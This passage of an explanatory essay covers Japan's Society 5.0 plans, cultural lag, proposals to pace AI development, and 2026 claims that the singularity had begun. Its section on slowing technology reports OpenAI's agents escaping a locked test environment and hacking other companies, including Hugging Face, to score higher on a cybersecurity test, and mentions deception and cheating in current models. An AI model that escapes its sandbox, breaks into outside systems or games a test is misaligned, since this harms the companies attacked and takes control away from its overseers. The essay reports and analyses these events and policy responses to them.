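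| Assumed start of information society | Length of industrial society (from 1790) | Length of information society (to 2016) | Year in which the stages shrink to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 160 years | 66 years | 2062 |
| 1975 | 185 years | 41 years | 2028 |
| 1990 | 200 years | 26 years | 2020 |

The result moves by 42 years without any change in the historical facts. Including farming does not improve the forecast, because the stages shortened by a factor of about 80 or 90 between farming and industry, far more than at the next step. The last interval also ends in 2016 because the cabinet adopted a plan that year, not because anyone observed a new society starting.

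Choosing different events removes the acceleration. The 2017 Keidanren article lists three "once-in-a-century transformations", spaced a hundred years apart: mechanisation in the second half of the eighteenth century, mass production in the second half of the nineteenth, and computerisation in the second half of the twentieth. Forecasters have used lists of milestones to date the singularity, and their results are equally sensitive to which events they include.

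This sensitivity matters little when the list only helps to set a goal. Older people in mountain villages would still need transport even if historians decided that information society was a late phase of industrial society. Hanson's eras of economic growth, for example, include no separate information era. That is a reason to doubt that computers began a new stage of economic history, but it doesn't undermine the Japanese government's aims.

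A goal and a forecast also fail in different ways. If Japan has not become a super smart society by 2050, the government will have missed a target, which it can pursue again or change. A forecast that the singularity will come in 2028 will be wrong if the year passes without it.

### How far the link with the singularity goes

The 2017 Keidanren article makes the clearest connection between Society 5.0 and the singularity. It says that machines are inventing machines, and mentions "talk" that AI will surpass human intelligence in the twenty-first century, which it calls the singularity. People would then, it says, have to think seriously about how to live. The article goes on to discuss inequality, happiness and the need for national agreement on what kind of society to aim for, and only then recommends Society 5.0 as a new model for growth. It treats the singularity as one of the worries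 that lead up to this proposal, but doesn't predict it or say that Society 5.0 would bring it about.

The official definitions of Society 5.0 in the 5th and 6th Plans and the Cabinet Office's explanation of them do not mention the singularity. The word also does not appear in the 7th Plan, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), which the cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026 to cover the years to March 2031. Society 5.0 does not include a threshold of machine intelligence, a limit on prediction or a point at which growth becomes infinite.

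Even so, two passages in the Cabinet Office's 7th Plan resemble ideas that other writers connect with the singularity. In the introduction, the government writes that advanced technology could overturn existing assumptions about values, social ethics and how people live. This is similar to the usual description of a transition after which earlier expectations no longer hold. It also complicates the idea of guiding technology by human values, since those values may change in the process.

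The other passage resembles a timescale definition, because it describes technology outpacing the institutions around it. The government says that the time between basic research and practical use has become much shorter, and that this has exposed problems in how institutions evaluate researchers, distribute money, protect inventions and consider ethics. JST's *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), a translated news article, calls the shortening "exponential". The Plan itself describes only an acceleration, and gives no measurements of how quickly the delay is shrinking.

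The five-year planning cycle is itself a human reference time. If a technology takes twenty years to get from the laboratory into general use, each plan covers a quarter of the process and officials can adjust. If it takes two years, a technology nobody considered when the cabinet adopted a plan can be in general use before the next one. The 6th Plan had been in force for about twenty months when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

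The government partly allows for this. It will publish a strategy every year within the five-year plan and review its choice of important technologies. But it also promises to support six strategic fields, including AI, quantum technology and fusion energy, for the whole five years, so that companies and universities know what to expect. These commitments conflict because the faster a field changes, the more often officials should reconsider it, which makes a five-year promise less useful.

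People also compare Society 5.0 with transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Keidanren similarly describes history as people using new tools to free themselves from restrictions, and it expects an "Internet of Abilities" through which people can share skills that AI systems have learned. Its main example is driving. But a self-driving car lets passengers use a skill without making them a different kind of person, whereas the brain implants that Kurzweil expects would change people directly.

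The government's Moonshot research programme comes closer to transhumanism. Its first goal is to free people from the limitations of body, brain, space and time by 2050, largely through remotely controlled robots and avatars. The Cabinet Office lists the programme among its policies for achieving Society 5.0. Society 5.0 therefore includes transhumanist ambitions, but they are peripheral, and a town could provide everything in the mountain village example without them.

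### Who belongs, and who decides

In *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0?* (2019), Matthew Gladden finds an apparent paradox in a "human-centred" society where people live alongside increasingly autonomous robots and AI systems. He distinguishes six categories of human and non-human members and asks how they differ. If robots work, give advice and keep people company, they take part in society in some sense, and the official definition does not specify whether such a society is still human-centred.

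The paradox is less alarming if, as Gladden argues, all six categories have counterparts in earlier societies. Human societies have always included non-human participants. A farming village, for instance, depended on oxen and dogs, but they did not decide how it was run. A society can therefore include non-humans and still put human interests first. The question would be harder if some AI systems had interests of their own, a possibility the Japanese plans do not discuss.

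A digital twin contains only the people and activities that somebody has measured. If a villager refuses to wear a sensor, or her neighbour has no telephone signal, planners may conclude that neither needs a vehicle. This is more likely to happen to older and more isolated people, whom Society 5.0 most often promises to help. Towns could reduce the problem by asking people directly and by keeping services that work without data, but this would cost money and lose some of the efficiency.

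A second worry is technocratic control, meaning government by experts whose decisions citizens can't easily challenge. The Cabinet Office's procedure raises this worry because planners redesign society in a computer model and then apply the result to real people. The model can show that a new timetable saves an hour a day, but not whether residents would rather keep the old one. Voters may also find it hard to reverse the planners' decisions once officials have built hospitals and roads around the model's assumptions.

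In reply, the government can point to its commitment to participation. The Cabinet Office's 7th Plan describes introducing new technology as a process of reaching social agreement, in which citizens, industry, researchers and officials share responsibility. It calls for two-way communication between experts and citizens, and for citizen participation in research.

However, the same section also promotes social technologies that encourage people to change their behaviour, and research on how to foster the public's awareness and values appropriately. This need not be sinister, since governments already do it when they campaign against smoking. But it weakens the reply, because the public's approval of a system is less convincing evidence that the system serves them if officials helped to shape the values by which they judge it. The extent depends on whether residents can reject a proposal,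 and the Plan gives them no general right to do so.

### Vague aims and slow delivery

It is hard to say what would count as achieving Society 5.0. "Economic development" and "the resolution of social issues" are matters of degree, and every government would claim to pursue them. The description of a super smart society is more precise but sets an impossible standard, because no society will supply all goods at exactly the right time and in the right amount. A timescale definition of the singularity at least gives people something they can check.

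Defenders could say that Society 5.0 is a vision meant to get ministries, companies and universities to work towards compatible ends, so it does not need to be measurable. They could add that a narrow target might exclude useful projects or encourage people to chase a number. The Cabinet Office's 7th Plan warns that meeting targets must not become an end in itself.

The reply would be more persuasive if the government measured well-being, which it says it cares about. None of the 7th Plan's 19 main indicators does. The indicator closest to Society 5.0 is the number of local governments and regions with smart-city services that can exchange data with one another, which should rise from 80 in fiscal 2025 to 180 in fiscal 2030. A town that connected its traffic, medical and energy data could be included in this total even if its residents waited as long for a doctor as before.

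Delivery has also been slow, by the government's own account. The summary of the 6th Plan that MAFF published says that digitalisation had become an end in itself, and that most of it made existing work more efficient without using the technology's real potential. For example, a hospital that replaces paper forms with electronic ones saves some time, but patients still make the same journeys and wait in the same queues. Five years later, in the 7th Plan, the government named a late shift to digital methods suited to the age of AI as one reason Japan's research and industry had fallen behind.

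Ten years is a short time to change a whole society, and roads, hospitals and habits last much longer than software. Progress is also slow partly because the aim is to tie technology to human values. An engineer can install a sensor in an afternoon, but the people who live with it may need months to agree on who can see the data. If officials skipped this step, they would deliver sooner but give critics of technocracy a stronger case. The need for agreement does not excuse electronic forms that merely reproduce paper ones, because they involve no difficult choice about values.

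### What the 7th Plan keeps

The name "Society 5.0" has almost disappeared from the Cabinet Office's 7th Plan. It appears only once, where the government describes the country it wants to create "with the existing Society 5.0 in mind". But the government still wants everyone to be able to pursue and achieve their own form of well-being, and still calls for knowledge that combines the sciences and the humanities. The phrase "human-centred society" appears in a passage on smart cities, along with the digital twins, shared data and AI that were meant to produce it.

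The order of the aims has changed. In the 2016 definition, technology makes it possible to pursue economic development and solve social problems together. In the 7th Plan, science and technology first produce lasting economic growth, and the strong economy then helps to solve social problems. The government now defines its future society in two parts, the first about a prosperous and secure country and the second about individual well-being.

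The OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) describes a similar shift, from the 6th Plan's emphasis on Society 5.0 as a social vision to the new plan's emphasis on basic research, growth through innovation and economic security. The 7th Plan's text largely supports this reading. Three of its six main themes are the revival of science, the choice of strategic technologies, and closer links between science and national security. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) reports that the 7th Plan is the first basic plan to promote research on technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described the plan on the day of its adoption as a strategy to make science, technology and innovation "a growth driver".

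The Cabinet Office's text makes the reasons fairly clear. Japan has fallen from fourth to thirteenth in the world for highly cited research papers. Public and private investment in research came to 86.3 trillion yen in the four years to March 2025, an average of about 21.6 trillion a year, so reaching the five-year target of 120 trillion would have required another 33.7 trillion in the fifth year. The new target is 180 trillion over five years. Other countries have also made advanced technology part of their security policy.

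A government that worries about falling behind is less free to choose technologies for their effect on well-being. Suppose it can fund either a new AI system for designing materials or a vehicle service for mountain villages. The materials system may bring growth and military advantages that rivals would otherwise gain, while the vehicle service mostly helps the villagers. The 7th Plan allows for both, but several of its indicators would track the materials research and none would measure the improvement in the villagers' lives.

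## How else have people tried to keep fast technological change in step with human values?

Society 5.0 depends on officials and citizens deliberately adjusting technology and social life to each other. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave a reason to expect such adjustment to come late. He distinguished material culture, such as tools, factories and houses, from the "adaptive" culture of laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to it. He argued that material culture usually changes first, and called the delay before adaptive culture catches up "cultural lag".

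One of Ogburn's main examples was accidents at work. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, and could lose the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident. That made some sense in a small workshop, but by about 1870 many people were getting hurt in factories and on railways in accidents that were no particular person's fault. Most states did not pass laws compensating workers without proof of fault until after 1910, so the lag lasted about forty years. Ogburn also described how Americans went on clearing forests as if wood were unlimited long after it had become scarce.

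Ogburn chose these cases himself, so they show that long lags happen but not how common they are. In a 1957 essay he set a stricter test. A researcher has to identify two parts of a culture, show that they once fitted together, show from dates that one changed earlier or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well. Anyone can check the dates, but whether two parts fit well is partly a matter of values. An employer who paid nothing for accidents, for example, may have thought the old law fitted well. Ogburn counted such vested interests among the causes of lag, so a legislature may act slowly even when it has enough time.

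### Time to apply values and to revise them

A lag matters morally because people need time to apply their values to a new technology. Suppose a legislature needs five years to write a good law for each technology and works on one at a time. It can keep up if a new technology arrives every ten years, but if one arrives every two years, after twenty years it has dealt with only four of the first ten, and the backlog keeps growing. The legislators' values have no effect on the other six, however good those values are.

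People also revise their values by living with a technology's effects. The compensation laws reflected a new view that injuries are a cost of industry rather than a private misfortune, which most people accepted only after decades of accidents and argument. Faster change makes this kind of learning harder. If a study follows children from age five to fifteen to measure a product's effects, and companies replace that product every year, the results will be about a version that children no longer use.

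In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By September he had concluded that AI companies should also slow down.

### Slowing the technology

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's response that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

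A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter's only request is that Washington support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow the research but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

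In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the July attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Researchers can study deception and cheating in current models, so he believed even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

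His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

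Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give schools and hospitals more time to adapt, but it would not stop AI systems from speeding up research inside the companies.

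Governments were divided. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged the companies to pace development together, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. President Trump, however, dismissed the need for guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In China, the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

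The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the opposite view from Trump on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among the G20 countries that people must keep control of AI and independent experts must be able to check developers' work. Burnham hopes to conclude it at a summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. On Amodei's timetable, the dangerous swarm could exist by September 2027, two months before the summit.

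### Waiting periods

On the day of Burnham's speech, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

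A fixed wait between generations of AI has a larger proportional effect when the generations are shorter. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to that time and a 90-day wait adds about half. If AI systems could design their successors almost instantly, the time between generations would consist almost entirely of the wait. The table shows this extreme case, with each model taken to be 10 per cent more capable than the last.

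| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Greatest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| 14 days | 26 | about 12 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 77% |
| 90 days | 4 | 46% |

Any fixed wait therefore rules out an infinite number of generations in a finite time, but a 14-day wait would still allow very rapid growth. The limits are looser than the table suggests because older models can keep doing research during the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called even the longer periods "too fast".

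The six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration it is meant to offset. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) instead describes development as twice as fast as the year before, a change that extra computers could also explain. A company working at double speed could stop for six weeks of the year and still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at its old pace.

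### Who would slow down first?

The usual objection to pacing is that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. A company that carries on takes the lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. Each company therefore has a reason to continue whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and countries face it too.

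Amodei argues that evaluators can check companies' promises and that laws can bind every company at once. He wants companies to set standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on evaluators seeing everything that matters. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

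Without such access, outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic's stock market listing documents had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, though only the company knows what difference it made.

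Vested interests, which Ogburn blamed for part of the lag, may also be slowing AI legislation. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had so far promoted only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make the new legislation one of his top priorities, and readers can judge that promise by the bills Anthropic supports in 2027.

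Others want a ban rather than a managed pace. An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it permanently. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and patients would wait longer for cures.

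The letter's conditions would do more than a waiting period to protect the time people need to form a judgement, because they depend on agreement rather than a set number of days. But they would also be much harder to enforce, and a single determined government could defeat them.

### Putting protective technologies first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He doubted that the world could permanently give up an important technology, since somebody would eventually develop it as long as research continued. But people could still try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that the defence against a dangerous technology is ready before the technology itself.

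If a cheap method of making dangerous viruses arrives in 10 years and a general defence against them in 15, the world will be unprotected for five years. If everyone slows all research to half speed, the method and the defence will arrive in 20 and 30 years, and the unprotected period will double to ten years. If researchers double the speed of work on the defence alone, it will be ready in seven and a half years, before the method arrives.

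A general slowdown can make things worse when the risk grows with the time spent unprotected. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "state risk" and contrasted it with a "step risk", which comes from the transition itself and depends on how well people have prepared. He classed the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, so more time to prepare could help there even though it would prolong other dangers.

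Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar idea, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted faster progress on things such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software that people can prove is secure, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. He favours decentralisation because a single authority strong enough to protect everyone could also dominate everyone. Communities with different values could all use better air filters, which make people safer without imposing a way of life.

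The main difficulty is that many technologies are equally useful for attack and defence. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program helps whoever uses it first. Amodei says that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its delay. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports Burnham as saying that Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Still, air filters are of little use to an attacker, and defenders can sometimes get a head start with tools that serve both sides. But a head start of a few months helps only organisations that can repair their systems in that time, which many hospitals and town councils can't.

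Defence also seems weaker against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Buterin later accepted that defence might not be enough. He suggested in a January 2025 essay that governments also prepare a way to slow development in an emergency, by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

### Social aims for industry

The European Commission's policy paper *Industry 5.0* (2021), by Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis, proposes aims for factories and other businesses, much as Society 5.0 does for a whole country. Its name refers to Industry 4.0, a German programme of the 2010s to connect machines and automate production. The three officials thought Industry 4.0 had concentrated on efficiency and paid too little attention to workers and the environment.

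They wanted industry to be human-centric, sustainable and resilient. A human-centric company adapts production to its workers' needs instead of expecting them to adapt to the latest machine. A sustainable one reuses materials and stays within the planet's limits. A resilient one can keep operating through a crisis such as the Covid-19 pandemic, when many European firms found that they depended on distant suppliers for essential parts.

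The first aim could change how a warehouse uses new technology. A manager might install sensors and software that set everyone's pace by the fastest worker, or might use the same sensors to adjust the height of each shelf and warn people before they strain their backs. A 60-year-old would have less adapting to do with the adjustable shelves.

Competition is a problem here too. If the considerate warehouse costs 3 per cent more to run, customers who see only prices will choose the other one. Defenders can answer that fewer injuries and resignations may offset the cost, and that European law can require every firm in the market to meet minimum standards. The Commission can also direct research money towards suitable projects. These answers work better for a local warehouse than for a car maker with rivals on other continents.

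The aims can also conflict. For example, keeping spare stock makes a factory more resilient but uses more materials. The officials give no rule for settling such conflicts and no measure of how human-centric a factory is, so a company could adopt the name without changing much.

### Changing people

People might also try to become faster themselves, rather than slow machines or redesign work. In his 1993 essay, Vinge recommended research on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to extend human thought. He thought it might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to direct connections between computers and nerves.

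Kurzweil expects people and machines to become so closely connected that the distinction between them disappears. He argues that a person is a pattern that survives while the body constantly replaces its material. On this view, someone who gradually adds artificial parts to their brain remains the same person, because each version remembers and resembles the one before. Human values would therefore continue in the people who held them.

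However, small changes can add up, so continuity at each step does not guarantee that the last version of a person will be much like the first. If each upgrade left 99 per cent of a person's values as they were, and the changes never cancelled out, only about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred upgrades. This is only an illustration, since values do not really come in percentages. Vinge saw the problem and wondered what fellow feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have with the person it had once been.

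A supporter of enhancement could reply that growing up also changes what people want. Few adults want what they wanted at six, and hardly anyone considers this a loss. The comparison is fair, but children grow up slowly, among people who already have adult values and can advise them. The first people to merge with machines would have no one to advise them from experience. An implant might also change the standard by which its owner judges it. Someone whose implant makes work effortless may come to care less about leisure and conclude that the implant was a great success.

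The surviving values might also belong mainly to the companies that design the implants or to the people who get them first. Vinge warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", since evolution has made people deadly competitors. Cheap, reversible implants would reduce this danger. Owners could switch them off for a month and consider whether they still approved of them. But if competition were moving fast, someone who spent a month without the implant might lose their job.

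### Pace and capacity

These proposals act on different parts of the ratio between the pace of change and people's capacity to adapt. Pacing slows change. Differential development changes which technologies come first and can leave the average pace the same. Industry 5.0 works mainly on the human side by reducing how much workers have to adapt, and the tools for faster deliberation that MacAskill and Moorhouse favour would help institutions in a similar way. Enhancement raises people's own capacity to adapt.

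If technology changes at ten times its normal pace, either halving that pace or doubling human capacity lowers the ratio of pace to capacity from ten to five. A slowdown lowers the ratio for everyone, while enhancement lowers it only for the enhanced, who would probably also invent things faster. If people who think twice as fast also double the pace of technology to twenty times normal, their own ratio returns to ten, and the ratio for anyone who declined enhancement rises to twenty.

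A limit defined relative to people could have the same weakness. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". If the limit is tied to the abilities of the most capable people, it will rise each time they upgrade themselves, and everyone else will have to keep up with more powerful machines.

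## Had the singularity begun by the end of 2026?

Between June 2025 and November 2026, heads and founders of several technology companies claimed that the singularity had begun or was close. Shivam traced their remarks up to July, and Jeremy Kahn collected most of the later ones in *Welcome to the singularity* (Fortune, 2026). The table lists the claims, with any definition the speaker gave.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Definition |
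|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | None |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" | None |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | None |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | None |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | None |
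| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | The world entered the singularity on 1 January | None, and they call the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | Superintelligence has arrived, and "Welcome to the singularity" | None, but he implies that superintelligence is enough |

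### What the speakers seem to have meant

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) combines parts of three accounts. It uses the image of an event horizon, which usually stands for a limit on prediction, but goes on to predict AI systems with novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Altman probably means that there is no way back, which is how Bostrom later used the image. "Takeoff" comes from Bostrom's account of superintelligence. But Altman also describes progress as exponential and "one smooth curve", which leaves no point at which a takeoff could start.

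Altman's essay also contains a conditional timescale test. He writes that the rate of progress would be quite different if AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times as fast. He reports a much smaller gain for 2025, with scientists saying they are two or three times as productive as before. If every part of research sped up that much, a decade's work would take between three and five years.

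On the podcast a year later, he added little beyond saying that people were now in the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". Journalists supplied differing definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, while The Week describes a point at which people can no longer keep up with its improvement. Altman may have meant either or neither. In the essay, he had called AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with no human help.

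Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made his claim in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. In the text of the lecture (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology, so that people find it hard to keep up. This is a timescale definition without numbers. Like Altman, he borrows from the other accounts. He quotes Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence, and his title is "Inside the Event Horizon".

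Clark and Altman agree that the singularity has begun but expect people to experience it differently. Clark thinks it will feel "confusing and disorienting", whereas Altman expected it to feel "impressive but manageable". If Altman is right about that, the change may not satisfy Clark's definition.

In *Import AI 482*, Clark still refers to "the singularity which has already begun". Most of the evidence in his lecture concerns what AI systems can do. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 2 per cent in November 2024 to 94 per cent. Physicists also tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored in the high eighties per cent. When the physicists checked the disputed answers,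 they found errors in several of their own, and the final score was 49 out of 50.

These results are impressive, but they are evidence for the cause in Clark's definition and only indirect evidence for the effect, which is faster science. The definition requires science to have sped up already, but Clark told his audience to expect that the pace "will speed up" in the coming years.

The Collisons wrote to Stripe's investors that the company had been "operating on that basis" since 1 January. This reads like a planning assumption, and a sensible company may plan for rapid change before anyone can prove it has begun.

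Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk about the singularity back to 2017 and notes that Musk had also promised AGI by 2025. Musk's remarks of January, July and November 2026 are consistent with each other if the singularity is a period lasting years, but they cannot all mark the arrival of a single event.

His November post at least had a specific occasion. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about the zeros of a function. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk's post named no model and gave no evidence. The announcement alone also doesn't show that other mathematicians have checked the proof. Even if the proof is correct, it shows extraordinary ability in only one field, by a person and a machine working together.

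Hassabis made the weakest claim, since being in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. Marcus, who rejects the other claims, calls this one "safer". According to Shivam, Hassabis made the remark after Google's developer conference in May and called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Kahn attributes the remark to a Stanford podcast, so Hassabis may have said it more than once.

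### What the critics required

Several critics said the singularity would not begin until machines could improve themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not think the threshold had been reached and doubted that Altman thought so either. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's statement in June that he expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thought current systems lacked the ability to keep learning. According to The Week, he compared using such a system to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

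"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told Business Insider. That is true if the singularity means Good's intelligence explosion, but false under a timescale definition if the progress is rapid enough. He was therefore rejecting the timescale definition without addressing the evidence.

Other critics argued that a singularity would require machines with goals of their own. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything", and Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said that a genuine singularity would include AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. None of the main definitions includes this condition. A machine that designed better machines only because its owners told it to would still meet the definition given by Good, who hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

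Two writers drew opposite conclusions about control from the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. James Barrat, who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived because AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test, that the usual safeguards were off, and that people could still shut the systems down. Their claims can both be true, since Barrat seems to mean that AI did something its makers had not authorised, and Marcus seems to mean that they could have stopped it.

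Marcus tests several definitions. He finds that people have not merged with computers, that they can still see some way into the future, and that no machine far surpasses people in everything. By his count, current systems can do at most two of ten tasks that he thinks an AI as good as the best humans should manage. His reply is more careful than most, but he does not test a timescale definition, the kind that best supports the declarations.

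The AI researcher Yann LeCun also objected to the claim of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Other users answered that driverless cars already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The second answer explains why teenagers learn so quickly, but machines still lack that ability.

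If superintelligence means surpassing the best human minds in nearly every field, examples like LeCun's and tests of ordinary perception are relevant. One such test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, has questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf. Clark reports that people scored 93.1 per cent and the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent. A system can therefore help to solve problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades and still be worse than most adults at simple visual judgements.

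Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as "made up". The two statements are consistent, since human-level AI need not bring about a singularity. But Huang seems to reject the concept altogether, and no measurement could test that view until the singularity was defined.

### What researchers and companies measured

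METR's "time horizon" is the length of the longest tasks that an AI agent completes at least half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Shivam gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings, so the horizon doubled about every three months.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Beyond that limit, the measure cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A correction in March had also cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, although at three months per doubling this shifts the curve by only about a month. A larger problem is that METR's tasks come mostly from software and similar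 work, where results are easy to check, and that an agent fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon. A twelve-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a hospital could leave an agent to do a twelve-hour job unsupervised.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the rate of progress in 2026 looks much like that of the previous two years. The clear acceleration came earlier, when the rate nearly doubled in about April 2024. People may have noticed it only in 2026 because the systems were by then good enough to affect their work.

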